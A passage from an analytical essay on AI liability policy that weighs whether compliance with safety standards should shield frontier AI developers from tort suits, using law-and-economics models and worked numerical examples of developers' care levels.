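Calfee and Craswell derive both results from one expression. Let x be the amount of risk a firm takes, B(x) its benefit from taking that risk, L(x) the expected harm to others, and F(x) the probability that a court will hold the firm liable. The firm maximises B(x) − F(x)L(x), while society wants to maximise B(x) − L(x). At the level that is best for society, x*, the firm's gain from taking slightly more risk is

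[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*)

where the prime marks the rate at which a quantity rises with risk. The first term is the added harm that the firm expects not to pay for, and it encourages too little care. The second is the added chance of liability multiplied by the whole expected loss, and it encourages too much. The two terms need not cancel even if courts are as likely to ask too much as too little. Calfee and Craswell find that too little care is most likely when proper care would cut the risk almost to zero. Too much care becomes likelier when a large expected harm remains despite proper care, or when the firm is averse to risk.

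The result depends on what a negligent firm has to pay for. Calfee and Craswell assume that it pays for the whole accident, including harm that proper care would not have prevented. Kahan (1989), in *Causation and Incentives to Take Care under the Negligence Rule*, rejected that assumption. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, explains Kahan's objection with a fence around a cricket ground. If the fence should be ten feet high and a court wrongly demands eleven, the owner of a ten-foot fence is liable only for balls that an eleven-foot fence would have stopped. In the example, extra care prevents only 2 of the 20 in expected harm, so a developer that took proper care would expect to pay 30% of 2, or 0.6. Its total cost would be 10.6, less than the 14 that extra care costs, so it would have no incentive to overspend.

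Schwartz finds Kahan's argument persuasive in principle but suspects that when nobody can tell whether a missing precaution would have prevented the harm, courts ignore the question. This uncertainty will often arise with AI, for example over whether a stricter filter would have stopped a determined attacker or only delayed him. Courts will encourage developers to take too much care if they ignore the question, and too little if they dismiss claims for lack of proof.

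Critics of a shield can also reply that tort law already gives credit for compliance, since a developer can show the jury its certificate. In the example, if the certificate reduced the chance of a wrong finding from 30% to below 20%, proper care would cost the developer less than 14, and extra care would no longer save it money. Cutting damages by a quarter would have the same effect, because proper care would then cost 14.5 and extra care about 14.7. Either change would leave victims with a claim. Supporters answer that no developer can know in advance how much weight a jury will give to a certificate, which is a fair point about the first few cases.

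Firms seem to value certainty for its own sake. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, note that large corporations lobby for clearer rules and will accept less favorable rules in exchange for clarity. A legislature that offers certainty can therefore require firms to meet a strict standard in return.

This premise is also difficult to apply to catastrophes. We can call the extra care in the example wasteful only because the table gives exact odds. If that care averted 5 of expected harm instead of 2, it would be justified, and the nervous developer would have made the right choice by accident. Nobody has reliable odds for AI catastrophes, so it is hard to say which developers are being too careful.

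### Premise 2: expert bodies judge safety better than juries

Ball argues that, without a shield, judges and juries "with no particular expertise" would write the first real standards for frontier AI, and that chance would determine who wrote them and which accidents they addressed. He also worries that a single bad ruling could set American developers back by more than a month in their competition with China.

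Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. A jury must decide what the defendant could have foreseen when it already knows that the harm occurred. Roese and Vohs (2012), in their research review *Hindsight Bias*, single out negligence and product liability among the areas of law where the bias matters.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested hindsight bias in negligence judgments with a case about a city drawbridge. One group of participants received only the information available before the accident and decided whether the risk of a flood justified paying someone to watch the bridge. Another group learned that the city had gone without a watcher and that a flood had followed, and decided whether the city had been negligent. According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, 24% of the first group thought the precaution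 necessary. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong essay *Hindsight bias*, 57% of the second group found the city negligent, and a warning about hindsight bias lowered the figure only to 56%. Conklin (2022), in *Mitigating Hindsight Bias*, quotes a description of earlier attempts to find a remedy as "largely unsuccessful".

AI cases could be especially prone to this bias. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin as saying that once someone points out a missed tumor on an X-ray, even lay jurors can see it, and they find it hard to excuse a specialist who did not. An attacker's messages to a model would look just as damning in court, although the developer first received them among millions of harmless ones.

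Experts are also prone to hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which professional judges who knew the outcome of a criminal case rated the harm as more foreseeable and found negligence more often. *Complexity in simulation-based education* notes that the bias also affects accident investigations. A safety standard therefore helps mainly because it predates the accident. Much of that advantage disappears if the standard is vague, because a court must then decide after the accident whether the developer complied. The early version of California's SB 813 would have avoided this problem, because a certificate alone was enough for the defense.

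Inferring carelessness from an accident can be rational, since careless firms have more accidents. The inference is stronger when precautions work better. In the table, an accident is only one and a half times as likely under low care as under proper care, so it is weak evidence of which the developer chose. Pelled, in *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias*, finds that uncertainty leads to excessive deterrence when precautions are relatively ineffective, and that courts make this worse by treating the accident as evidence of fault.

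Juries also have one advantage over the experts who write a standard, because they know what went wrong. In the $10 billion cyberattack described earlier, a jury that blamed the developer for not monitoring accounts would be right, even though the standard did not require it. Ball himself writes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, so an expert body writing a standard today would have to guess the answers to many of the same questions as a jury. Whether it would guess better overall is unknown. Schwartz complained in 1998 that there was no evidence on how often courts err in setting the standard of care, and without such evidence the comparison between juries and expert bodies rests mostly on laboratory studies of one bias.

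### Premise 3: developers need a reward to adopt voluntary standards

A demanding standard costs money and may delay a release. The rows for hard-to-prove claims show why a developer might refuse it. If the standard requires proper care, a developer that adopts it pays a total of 14, while one that stays with low care pays 13. A safe harbor removes expected damages for adopters, which lowers the cost of adoption to 10, so the developer adopts the standard. In this case the shield raises the level of care, provided that the standard requires proper care.

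Schwartz describes a second group of models, in which a firm chooses whether to comply with a rule or break it. In these models, courts weaken the incentive to comply when they wrongly punish firms that comply, and also when they wrongly excuse firms that don't. Joining a certification scheme is largely a choice of this kind. A safe harbor corrects the first mistake but not the second, so developers outside the scheme can still hope that their victims will fail to prove a case.

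A liability shield is a weak incentive for a firm that doesn't fear lawsuits. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht points out that Ball's plan needs tort liability to remain threatening, which gives lawmakers a reason not to fix a system that Ball considers close to a lottery. Leicht also doubts that the threat would work when it matters most. A developer that believes it is about to release a world-changing system may expect courts to be irrelevant afterwards, and would then have little reason to accept an audit in exchange for protection from lawsuits.

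Ball makes a related concession in his newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, writing that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to reduce catastrophic risks, because managers tend to put such extreme costs out of their minds. If so, a shield for catastrophes would do little to weaken deterrence. But it would also be a poor reward for following standards, since managers seldom think about the liability it would remove. Protection from frequent, smaller lawsuits might attract them more.

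Developers have other reasons to adopt standards. Ball expects frontier companies to rely heavily on their reputations when they sell to businesses in regulated industries, and he suggests that a quasi-governmental certificate could matter far more to them than an ordinary fine. A certificate that valuable might attract developers even without protection from lawsuits. Other industries offer some evidence of how much a shield adds to these motives.

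### Premise 4: fear of liability can stop valuable activity

Even a careful firm may abandon a product if it cannot predict its legal costs. Ball points to the 1980s, when makers of vaccines, airplanes and sports equipment, along with day care providers and town governments, struggled to afford or even obtain liability insurance. Society loses a great deal when the abandoned product is as valuable as a vaccine.

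Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, built a model of this problem that supports a full safe harbor under some conditions. Each firm decides whether to enter an activity and whether to take a costly precaution, which is useless for "safe" firms but worth its cost for "unsafe" ones. After an accident, a court always knows whether the firm took the precaution, but it sometimes mistakes a safe firm for an unsafe one. A safe firm that skipped the precaution may then have to pay damages, and that risk may deter it from entering the activity.

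Courts can handle the problem alone if firms capture the full benefit of what they do. But sometimes society gains more from an activity than the firm does, as with a drug whose inventor cannot charge every patient what it is worth to them. A legal cost that is small compared with the social benefit may then keep the firm out. If the government cannot subsidise the firm, the next best option is to lower its legal risk. A regulator therefore classifies firms in advance, and the law reduces damages for those it classifies as safe. The regulator makes errors too, so this helps only if it classifies firms accurately enough.

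How much the law should reduce damages depends on the unsafe firms that the regulator mistakenly classifies as safe. With a full safe harbor, these firms enter and skip the precaution. Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that this outcome is acceptable if the activity's social benefit is at least as large as the expected harm from an unsafe firm that takes no precaution (the probability of an accident times the damage it does). If the benefit is smaller, the law should reduce damages without eliminating them, which drives out some of the misclassified firms and keeps the safe ones. For example, a 1% chance of a $10 billion accident is an expected harm of $100 million, so a full safe harbor would require a social benefit of at least $100 million from each unsafe release. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that vaccines and drugs may pass this test but that airline maintenance doesn't, because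 few flights are worth the risk of a badly maintained plane.

Frontier AI fits some of the assumptions. Users and other businesses probably gain more from a new model than its developer can charge them, and courts may well misjudge which models are safe. But developers have kept releasing frontier models without a shield, so there is little sign that fear of lawsuits is deterring them. Smaller companies may be easier to deter. Governments can also support AI in other ways, such as paying for computing power or research.

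Two of the model's other assumptions fit AI developers less well. It assumes courts can see exactly which precautions a developer took, but they would not, since safeguards change often and the records are inside the company. It also leaves out judgment-proof firms, which cannot pay the full damages they could owe. A real developer cannot lose more than it has, which already limits its fear of a trillion-dollar lawsuit and therefore the need for a shield to reduce that fear.

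The result of the benefit test depends on the disaster being considered. If a careless release carries a 1% chance of $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, and far fewer releases would pass. The relevant benefit may also be smaller than it looks, because if a rival will offer a similar model in two months, society loses only two months of use when one developer holds back.

Most importantly, a firm in this model gets the safe harbor because a regulator has judged that particular firm safe. Illinois SB 3444 would have protected developers without that judgment, so the model doesn't support the bill. Ball's licensed certifiers come closer to making such a judgment, but they would check whether a developer meets a standard, not whether its activity is worth the remaining risk.

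### AI as a platform like electricity or the telephone

Ball has another argument for limiting liability that does not depend on courts making mistakes. It rests on the earlier comparison of AI with platform technologies, which for him include the railroad, the telephone, electricity and the internet. A power company may have to pay if a neglected line starts a fire, but nobody can sue it over a crime that a customer used electricity to commit. These technologies have so many uses that making their providers liable for misuse would amount to making them liable for the harms of civilization itself. Ball imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water confers human intelligence. If the seller of the water were liable for everything people later did with their minds, nobody would sell it for long.

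The comparison is a persuasive argument against unlimited liability, which negligence law doesn't impose. The water seller would be liable only for harm closely enough connected to a failure to take reasonable care. Ball anticipates this reply and argues that foreseeability cannot limit liability for intelligence, because almost any human act is a foreseeable use of it. He is right that foreseeability alone would do little to limit liability, but victims would still have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken.

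AI developers can also do far more about misuse than a power company, which cannot tell whether its electricity runs a hospital or a forger's printer. A developer can train its model to refuse certain requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Ball includes monitoring for illicit requests and resistance to manipulation among the safety tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. He also argues that stopping mass fraud at the developer is often more efficient than pursuing each fraudster. These are good reasons to hold careless developers liable.

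The analogy is stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot monitor use, and Ball fears that courts would always fault them for lacking the safeguards of closed models, which would amount to strict liability. A careful court would ask whether the benefits of openness justified the risk of release, but a jury might skip that question after a disaster.

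As Ball acknowledges, many of the older platform industries are also among the most heavily regulated in America. Their providers had to obey the rules and did not get protection in exchange for joining a voluntary scheme, so the comparison is at least as good an argument for compulsory standards as for voluntary ones.

### Requiring the standard by law

A legislature that wants developers to follow a standard can order them to, as Illinois did with yearly audits. In the table's hard-to-prove case, low care saves the developer only $1 million compared with proper care. A fine with an expected cost slightly above that would lead the developer to take proper care, as a safe harbor would, but without taking away victims' claims.

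Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model contains an argument against this approach. A fine for skipping a precaution falls on every firm that skips it, including safe firms that the regulator has misclassified. Damages fall only on firms that have an accident and then lose in court, so they burden safe firms less. But this advantage depends on every firm being able to pay. If a catastrophe would bankrupt a developer, the only penalty the developer takes seriously may be one imposed before the accident.

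Ball's objection to a central AI regulator is political. He expects the regulator to defer to the companies it oversees because they know more than it does. He also expects lawyers, doctors, teachers and other professions to lobby it for rules that protect their jobs from AI. It might also be underfunded. He notes that the federal agency enforcing export controls on AI chips lacks adequate funding, even though those controls have bipartisan support.

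These are serious problems for a single regulator that writes all the rules, but a mandate doesn't require a single regulator. The law could make every frontier developer pick one of several competing certifiers. This is close to the original version of Ball's idea, much of which he took from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. In the passage he quotes from their paper, regulated companies "must choose a regulator" but may switch between them. Ball adds the liability reward only because he makes joining optional.

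He does so for two reasons. An optional scheme has to compete with ordinary tort law, so developers' choices would show which they find more workable. It also leaves room for a company with a better safety method than the official one. In his newsletter essay, Ball imagines a startup that ignores the industry's best practices, relies on its own invention and insures against the remaining risk. That freedom is valuable when insurance can cover the damage if the method fails, but otherwise the startup is exposing people to a risk they never agreed to take.

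## The economics of using regulation and liability together

A legislature that requires a safety standard still has to decide whether developers who meet it remain liable for harm. Economists use the term "joint use" for requiring a firm both to obey a regulation and to pay for the harm it causes. A full compliance shield replaces joint use with regulation alone, because developers who meet the standard are no longer liable, so judging a shield requires comparing the two. Most economic models of the question favor joint use, but they rest on assumptions that a supporter of a shield can dispute.

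### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether firms can pay for the harm they do, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves decisions about care to the firm, so it works well when the firm understands its own risks better than an official could. For example, no agency knows much about the danger that a particular tree poses to a nearby garage. Regulation works better when the danger is obvious to everyone, as with speeding past a school, or when judging it takes medical or ecological expertise that firms may lack.

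AI developers know far more about their own models than any agency does, which favors liability. But Ramakrishnan (2026), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that society also relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and wants government institutions or neutral outside experts to make sure that developers investigate properly. This argument supports adding regulation, but it does not justify removing liability from developers who comply.

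The case for regulation is stronger when firms can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Such a "judgment-proof" firm treats any harm beyond its assets as somebody else's loss, and so takes too little care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that studies of environmental liability found strong evidence of this effect. Compulsory insurance can reduce the problem by making the firm pay an annual premium for the risk of a remote disaster. Few judgment-proof firms would buy this insurance voluntarily, since it would cover damages they could never be made to pay.

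Regulation also works better than liability when firms can expect to escape lawsuits. They may escape because victims can't trace the harm to its source, because the harm takes years to appear, or because it is spread so thinly that no single victim finds it worthwhile to sue. Victims of an AI catastrophe could struggle to prove both carelessness and causation, as the $10 billion cyberattack showed.

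Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to check every firm. If each firm has a 0.03% chance of causing an accident and the resulting claim costs $200 to settle, the liability system costs an average of 6 cents per firm, and few inspections cost that little. This difference matters little for frontier AI, because there are only a handful of developers to check and the harm in question starts at $1 billion.

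Of the four factors, AI developers' knowledge favors liability, while their limited assets and the obstacles to suing them favor regulation.

### Shavell's formal model

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) models the first three factors mathematically. A firm that spends x on care has probability p(x) of causing an accident, which would do harm h. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar lowers the probability by less than the one before. Firms differ in h, which ranges from a to b. Each firm knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h is distributed across firms.

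Society wants each firm to minimise x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. The best level of care, x*(h), satisfies

−p′(x)h = 1

which means that the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. More dangerous firms should therefore spend more.

Suppose first that there is only strict liability. Let y be a firm's assets and q the probability that its victims sue. The firm then minimises

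x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}

because it cannot pay more than it owns and may not have to pay at all. It acts as if the harm were q · min{h, y}, so it takes too little care unless suit is certain and its assets cover the harm. More dangerous firms still take more care than safer ones, up to the point where the harm exceeds their assets.

Under regulation alone, the regulator must set one standard, s, for every firm because it cannot tell them apart. The best choice, s*, is the level of care that would suit a firm of average danger. Firms safer than average spend too much on care, and firms more dangerous than average spend too little.

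Under joint use, each firm spends either s or the amount that liability alone would induce, whichever is larger. Shavell proves that the best policy depends on how well liability works:

- If suit is certain and every firm can pay in full, liability alone is best.
- If suit is very unlikely or assets are very small, regulation alone is best, and liability adds nothing.
- In between, joint use is best, with a standard below s*.

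In the middle case, the lower standard saves the safer firms money, while liability leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than it requires. Shavell regards this case as typical, and in the published version, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he calls using regulation and liability together "generally socially advantageous".

His numerical example has firms that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, with every amount in that range equally common. If regulation is the only tool, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care. With liability as well, the best standard is as follows:

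| Firms' assets | Chance that victims sue | Best standard | Firms that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All |

In the first two rows, liability leads most firms to do more than the standard requires. In the last row, liability is too weak to change what any firm does.

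Shavell also considers a regulator who knows something that firms don't. Suppose every firm could cause some additional harm, which firms expect to be $10,000. If the regulator knows that it is $20,000, the best standard in the first row rises from $70 to $81, and using that standard together with liability is still better than regulation alone. If the regulator knows that it is zero, no standard is needed, because liability already makes firms careful enough. A government might have this kind of advantage over AI developers if, say, its intelligence agencies knew how close a terrorist group was to building a biological weapon.

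### What the model implies for a shield

In Shavell's model, a full shield never makes society better off. A firm's expected liability for a harm, q · min{h, y}, is never more than the harm itself, h, so liability never makes a fully informed firm take more care than is best for society. When liability leads a firm to exceed the standard, it therefore brings the firm closer to the best level of care. With a shield, the firm would only meet the standard, and society would be worse off. Shavell notes that the ordinary legal rule, under which compliance does not give immunity, is consistent with this result.

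In the model, a standard designed to work alongside liability is also too weak to replace it. In the first row of the table, care and expected harm total about $95 per firm when regulation and liability are used together. If the legislature grants a full shield and raises the standard to $86.12, the total is only slightly higher, at about $96. If it grants the shield but leaves the standard at $70, the total rises to about $120. A legislature that wants to offer a shield should therefore tighten the standard first. Illinois SB 3444 would have granted a full shield on conditions that set no minimum level of safety.

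In the last row, a shield would move the cost of accidents from firms to their victims without changing how much care anyone takes. A supporter of a shield could argue that AI developers are in this position, but would then be admitting that the shield does not improve safety.

### An example with six developers

The next example applies Shavell's reasoning to AI, with all amounts in millions of dollars. Each of six developers has assets of 4,000 and could cause a disaster costing 10,000. Liability is strict, and victims always sue and win, but they can collect no more than the developer owns. Each developer chooses care level 0, 1 or 2. Five developers are low-hazard, and one is high-hazard, perhaps because its model is better at hacking. The regulator does not know which developer is high-hazard.

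| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Low-hazard: chance of disaster | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Low-hazard: expected harm | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| **Low-hazard: total cost to society** | **40** | **30** | **40** |
| Low-hazard: expected damages | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| **Low-hazard: developer's own cost if liable** | **16** | **18** | **34** |
| High-hazard: chance of disaster | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
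| High-hazard: expected harm | 120 | 80 | 20 |
| **High-hazard: total cost to society** | **120** | **90** | **50** |
| High-hazard: expected damages | 48 | 32 | 8 |
| **High-hazard: developer's own cost if liable** | **48** | **42** | **38** |

Expected harm is the chance of disaster times 10,000, but expected damages are that chance times only 4,000, because a developer can pay no more than that.

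Society does best when the five low-hazard developers choose level 1, at a cost of 30 each, and the high-hazard developer chooses level 2, at a cost of 50. The total cost is 5 × 30 + 50 = 200.

With liability alone, the low-hazard developers choose level 0, because 16 is less than 18. The high-hazard developer chooses level 2, because 38 is its lowest cost. The total is 5 × 40 + 50 = 250.

With a uniform standard and a full shield, developers pay no damages, so none does more than the standard requires. The total cost to society would be 5 × 40 + 120 = 320 with a standard at level 0, 5 × 30 + 90 = 240 at level 1, and 5 × 40 + 50 = 250 at level 2. The regulator therefore chooses level 1.

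Now suppose that the regulator requires level 1 and developers remain liable. The low-hazard developers can no longer choose level 0, so they choose level 1, which costs each of them 18, over level 2, which would cost 34. The high-hazard developer chooses level 2 because it costs 38, compared with 42 for level 1. The total is 5 × 30 + 50 = 200, the best attainable.

| Rule | Low-hazard developers | High-hazard developer | Total cost to society |
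|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Level 0 | Level 2 | 250 |
| Standard at level 1 with a full shield | Level 1 | Level 1 | 240 |
| Standard at level 1 with liability | Level 1 | Level 2 | 200 |

Compared with joint use, the shield costs society 40. The whole loss comes from the high-hazard developer, whose chance of causing a disaster rises from 0.2% to 0.8%. The six developers together save 68, because they spend 60 on care instead of 128 on care and damages. Victims lose 108, because they suffer 60 more in expected harm and no longer receive the 48 in expected damages they would have received under joint use.

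If a regulator could identify the high-hazard developer, it could require level 2 from that developer alone. The standard would then achieve the best outcome without liability, and a shield would do no harm. Liability is useful in the example because it leads the high-hazard developer to choose level 2 without the government having to identify it. This works only if the developer has assets of at least about 3,333, since with less it too would stop at level 1.

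The choice of strict liability also affects the result. Under a negligence rule, if courts never made mistakes, a developer that took the right level of care would pay no damages. Care would cost a low-hazard developer 10, compared with 16 in expected damages at level 0, and the high-hazard developer 30, compared with at least 42 for doing less. All six would choose the right level without a standard, but a shield for developers at level 1 would still cause the same harm.

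### Schmitz on firms' wealth

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, argued that Shavell's case for using regulation and liability together depends on a mistake that courts could correct. In Shavell's model, firms sometimes escape suit, but those that are sued pay only for the harm they caused. If courts set damages at the harm divided by the probability of suit, firms would on average pay for the full harm they cause. For example, if victims sue after only half of all accidents, courts would double the damages.

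With damages set in this way, Schmitz finds that if all firms are equally wealthy, joint use is never better than using the better tool alone. Firms that can afford the damages already take the right amount of care. A low standard affects only the safest of these firms and makes them waste money. A standard high enough to affect the firms that cannot pay requires more care than liability would induce from any firm, so liability becomes redundant. Shavell had noted a version of this result in a footnote to his working paper, where he writes that joint use adds nothing in his model when victims are certain to sue.

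Joint use is best in the six-developer example even though the developers are equally wealthy and victims always sue. This does not contradict Schmitz's result, which covers firms that differ only in how much harm they would cause. Two such firms that cannot pay in full both stand to lose everything they own, with the same probability, so liability affects them equally even if one would cause much more harm. The six developers differ in their chances of causing a disaster, and every disaster would exceed their assets. The threat of losing 4,000 is enough to move the high-hazard developer to level 2 because the extra care reduces its risk so much. Real AI developers probably differ both in how likely they are to cause a disaster and in how much harm it would do.

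The equal-wealth result does not support a shield either. If firms are rich enough, Schmitz advises keeping liability and dropping the standard. If they are too poor, the standard alone determines how much care they take, and liability is unnecessary but harmless.

When wealth varies among firms, Schmitz agrees with Shavell that using regulation and liability together can be best. The standard controls poor firms, which have little to lose in court, while liability makes rich and dangerous firms take more care than the standard requires. As in Shavell's model, the best standard is lower than it would be without liability. The varying-wealth case fits AI better than the equal-wealth case, because developers range from start-ups to some of the richest companies. Courts are also unlikely to set damages at h/q, since they normally reserve punitive damages for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness.

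Schmitz adds that if the standard could depend on wealth, it should apply only to poor firms, and liability should control the rich ones. California, New York and Illinois do nearly the opposite by placing their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those laws may still be sensible, since the largest developers probably have the most dangerous models and even they could not pay for the worst disasters. But on Schmitz's reasoning, shielding large developers would weaken liability for the firms that respond to it most.

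Another reason to use both is that damages cannot fully compensate people for death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that negligence liability alone is inefficient in such cases and that the best policy may combine it with regulation. However, the model concerns potential victims who can affect their own exposure to the risk, and people can do little to avoid a pandemic or a power grid failure.

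### Uncertain negligence standards

Shavell and Schmitz both assume that firms know what the courts will do. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) drops that assumption, building on Calfee and Craswell's work on uncertain legal standards. In its model, firms can always pay damages and victims always sue, but firms do not know how much care a court will demand.

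In the 1987 working paper, Kolstad and colleagues prove that the firm takes too little care if it is very uncertain about what courts will demand, if additional care is expensive, or if it expects courts to be lenient. It takes too much care if the uncertainty is small but not zero, if additional care is cheap, or if it expects courts to be harsh.

A regulatory standard changes what the firm expects from the courts. Once the law requires a minimum level of care s, the firm can rule out the possibility that a court will accept less, so it considers every stricter requirement more likely. The firm therefore takes more care, even if it was already taking more than s. This helps if the firm was taking too little care and does harm if it was taking too much. Where a standard helps, the regulator should set it below the socially optimal level, because liability will induce the remaining care. Ewerhart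 and Schmitz (1998), in a comment under the same title, found that the argument needs one further, mild assumption.

AI currently seems closer to the case of too little care. There is hardly any case law on catastrophic harm, so developers must be very uncertain about what courts will demand. Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a new technology with this problem. Combining a standard with liability should therefore improve matters. As courts decide more cases, the uncertainty will shrink, and excessive care could become more common.

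This model offers more support for a shield than Shavell's does. Schmitz points out that it gives no reason to use liability at all, because regulation alone can always produce the right level of care. The firms are all alike and the regulator knows how much care they should take, so it can require that level. A shield attached to such a standard would stop firms that are nervous about liability from taking too much care. But the regulator would need to know the right level. If it set the lower standard that works best alongside liability and then granted a shield, firms would take too little care.

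### "Soft Regulators, Tough Judges"

In *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*, De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2007) offer an economic explanation of why courts treat breaking a safety rule so differently from obeying it. They argue that a weak standard can be enough to make demanding courts effective, even if firms cannot pay for all the harm they cause.

Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes slightly less care than courts require saves a little money but faces the full risk of liability, so doing this is rarely worthwhile. Taking far less care can be worthwhile for a judgment-proof firm, because the firm saves a lot of money and can lose only its assets. The regulator therefore only has to prevent large shortfalls in care.

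In a new example, again in millions of dollars, one developer has assets of 4,000 and could cause a disaster costing 10,000. Level 2 is best for society, and courts require it.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of disaster | 0.45% | 0.30% | 0.18% |
| Total cost to society | 45 | 40 | 38 |
| **Developer's cost under negligence** | **18** | **22** | **20** |
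| Developer's cost with a shield from level 1 | Not allowed | 10 | 20 |

Without a standard, the developer takes no care, because that costs it 18, while level 1 would cost 22 and level 2 would cost 20. Once the regulator requires at least level 1, the developer chooses level 2, the cheapest remaining option. Level 2 is also best for society, so the developer takes the right level of care even though the standard is too low. If complying with level 1 also shields the developer from all liability, the developer stops at level 1.

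The standard doesn't have to be exact. Let x* be the cost of the care that courts require and t the developer's assets. Any standard will work if it lies between x* and the lower level x_r at which

x_r + p(x_r)t = x*

so the regulator needs less information than if it had to find the ideal level itself. It can also impose smaller fines, because the threat of damages provides part of the incentive to comply. Both advantages disappear under a full shield. A damages cap would weaken them too, since t can stand equally well for a legal limit on liability. If the cap is low enough, a rich developer will behave as if it were judgment-proof.

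De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci also distinguish precautions that prevent an accident, such as a ship's radar, from those that limit its damage, such as lifeboats. A firm that would go bankrupt either way pays the same amount even if it makes the accident smaller. In the example above, the developer has no financial reason to pay for an emergency shutdown system that would halve the harm from 10,000 to 5,000, since it would lose its 4,000 in both cases. If a firm is rich enough, the regulator may need to require only the precautions that limit damage and can leave prevention to the courts. If complying with such a standard shielded the firm from liability, neither the regulator nor the courts would be responsible for prevention.

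The theory requires courts to set the right level of care and developers to know what it is, which is doubtful for AI at present. The sudden jump in liability also disappears if courts award damages only for harm that the missing care would have prevented, as in Kahan's analysis of the negligence rule. The mechanism then works only if extra care also reduces the size of the accident, and the same is true under strict liability. If firms differ, a single standard can bring some of them to the right level of care, but perhaps not all.

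De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci argue that compliance should not settle liability when the standard is a deliberate minimum, but that it might when regulators are better than courts at deciding how much risk society should accept. The lawyer Peter Huber and the economist Kip Viscusi made the second argument, for shields, in the 1980s. That argument is hard to apply to today's frontier AI laws, which do not set an acceptable level of risk.

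### Which assumptions a defender of a shield must reject

A defender of a shield can first argue that the regulator can tell developers apart. Ball's licensed certifiers might learn enough from their audits to demand more from the dangerous developers, in which case a shield would do little damage. But the certifiers would also need the authority to set different requirements for different developers. If they applied the same checklist to everyone, the problem in the six-developer example would recur, however careful their audits were.

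The defender can also reject the assumption that liability never makes firms too careful. Kolstad and colleagues show how uncertainty in the courts could make firms too careful, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer show how court errors could drive out useful activity. A chapter in the National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) argues that "courts are not very good at acting like agencies", but it treats this as a reason to set up regulatory institutions, which a country can do without abolishing liability. The defender needs the stronger claim that courts would do more harm than good even with a regulator in place. Chan's *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (2026) finds that the best rule for medical AI depends on the circumstances and could be a safe harbor, negligence, strict liability or something else.

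One could also argue that liability doesn't affect how much developers spend on safety, because they may be too poor to pay damages or may pass the cost on. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model to other businesses. It finds that, in some conditions, making the provider liable raises its fees but leaves its safety investment and profits unchanged. In other conditions, liability can increase or reduce investment. If liability has no effect on investment, a shield doesn't reduce safety, but it also gives developers little reason to accept a demanding standard in return.

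Finally, all these models assume that the legislature can impose the standard on everyone. If developers will accept it only in exchange for a shield, and the legislature will not compel them, joint use is not available. In the six-developer example, that leaves liability alone, at 250, or the standard with a shield, at 240, so the shield is better. All six developers would volunteer, because a low-hazard developer would pay 10 instead of 16 and the high-hazard developer would pay 10 instead of 38.

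This is probably the best economic argument for a shield, but it depends on the mix of developers. Each low-hazard developer that joins saves society 10 and each high-hazard one costs it 40, so the shield is worthwhile only if there are more than four low-hazard developers for each high-hazard one. High-hazard developers also have the most to gain from joining, even though they are the ones society most needs to keep exposed to lawsuits.

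Some AI-specific work also casts doubt on reducing liability in exchange for precautions. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans 2026) models a developer's liability together with a period of restricted access, during which attackers cannot use the system. A longer period calls for liability at least as high as a shorter one does, because liability's incentives can do more good while attackers are shut out. If delay is costly, a shorter period with partial liability may be better. In that model, stronger precautions go with stronger liability, whereas a compliance shield reduces liability for developers who take more precautions.

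## The argument that a shield turns minimum standards into a ceiling

Under ordinary negligence law, a safety standard works as a floor, because a jury can still fault a developer for omitting a precaution that the standard left out. Critics argue that a compliance shield would turn the floor into a ceiling. Economic models that combine standards with liability support this argument, since a shielded developer in those models stops at the standard even when more care would be worth its cost. But the models mostly treat care as a quantity that the developer chooses. They leave out how developers discover new risks, how safety methods improve, who writes the standard and what the public learns from lawsuits. A shield could cause harm in each of these areas, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

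### Known risks that the standard misses

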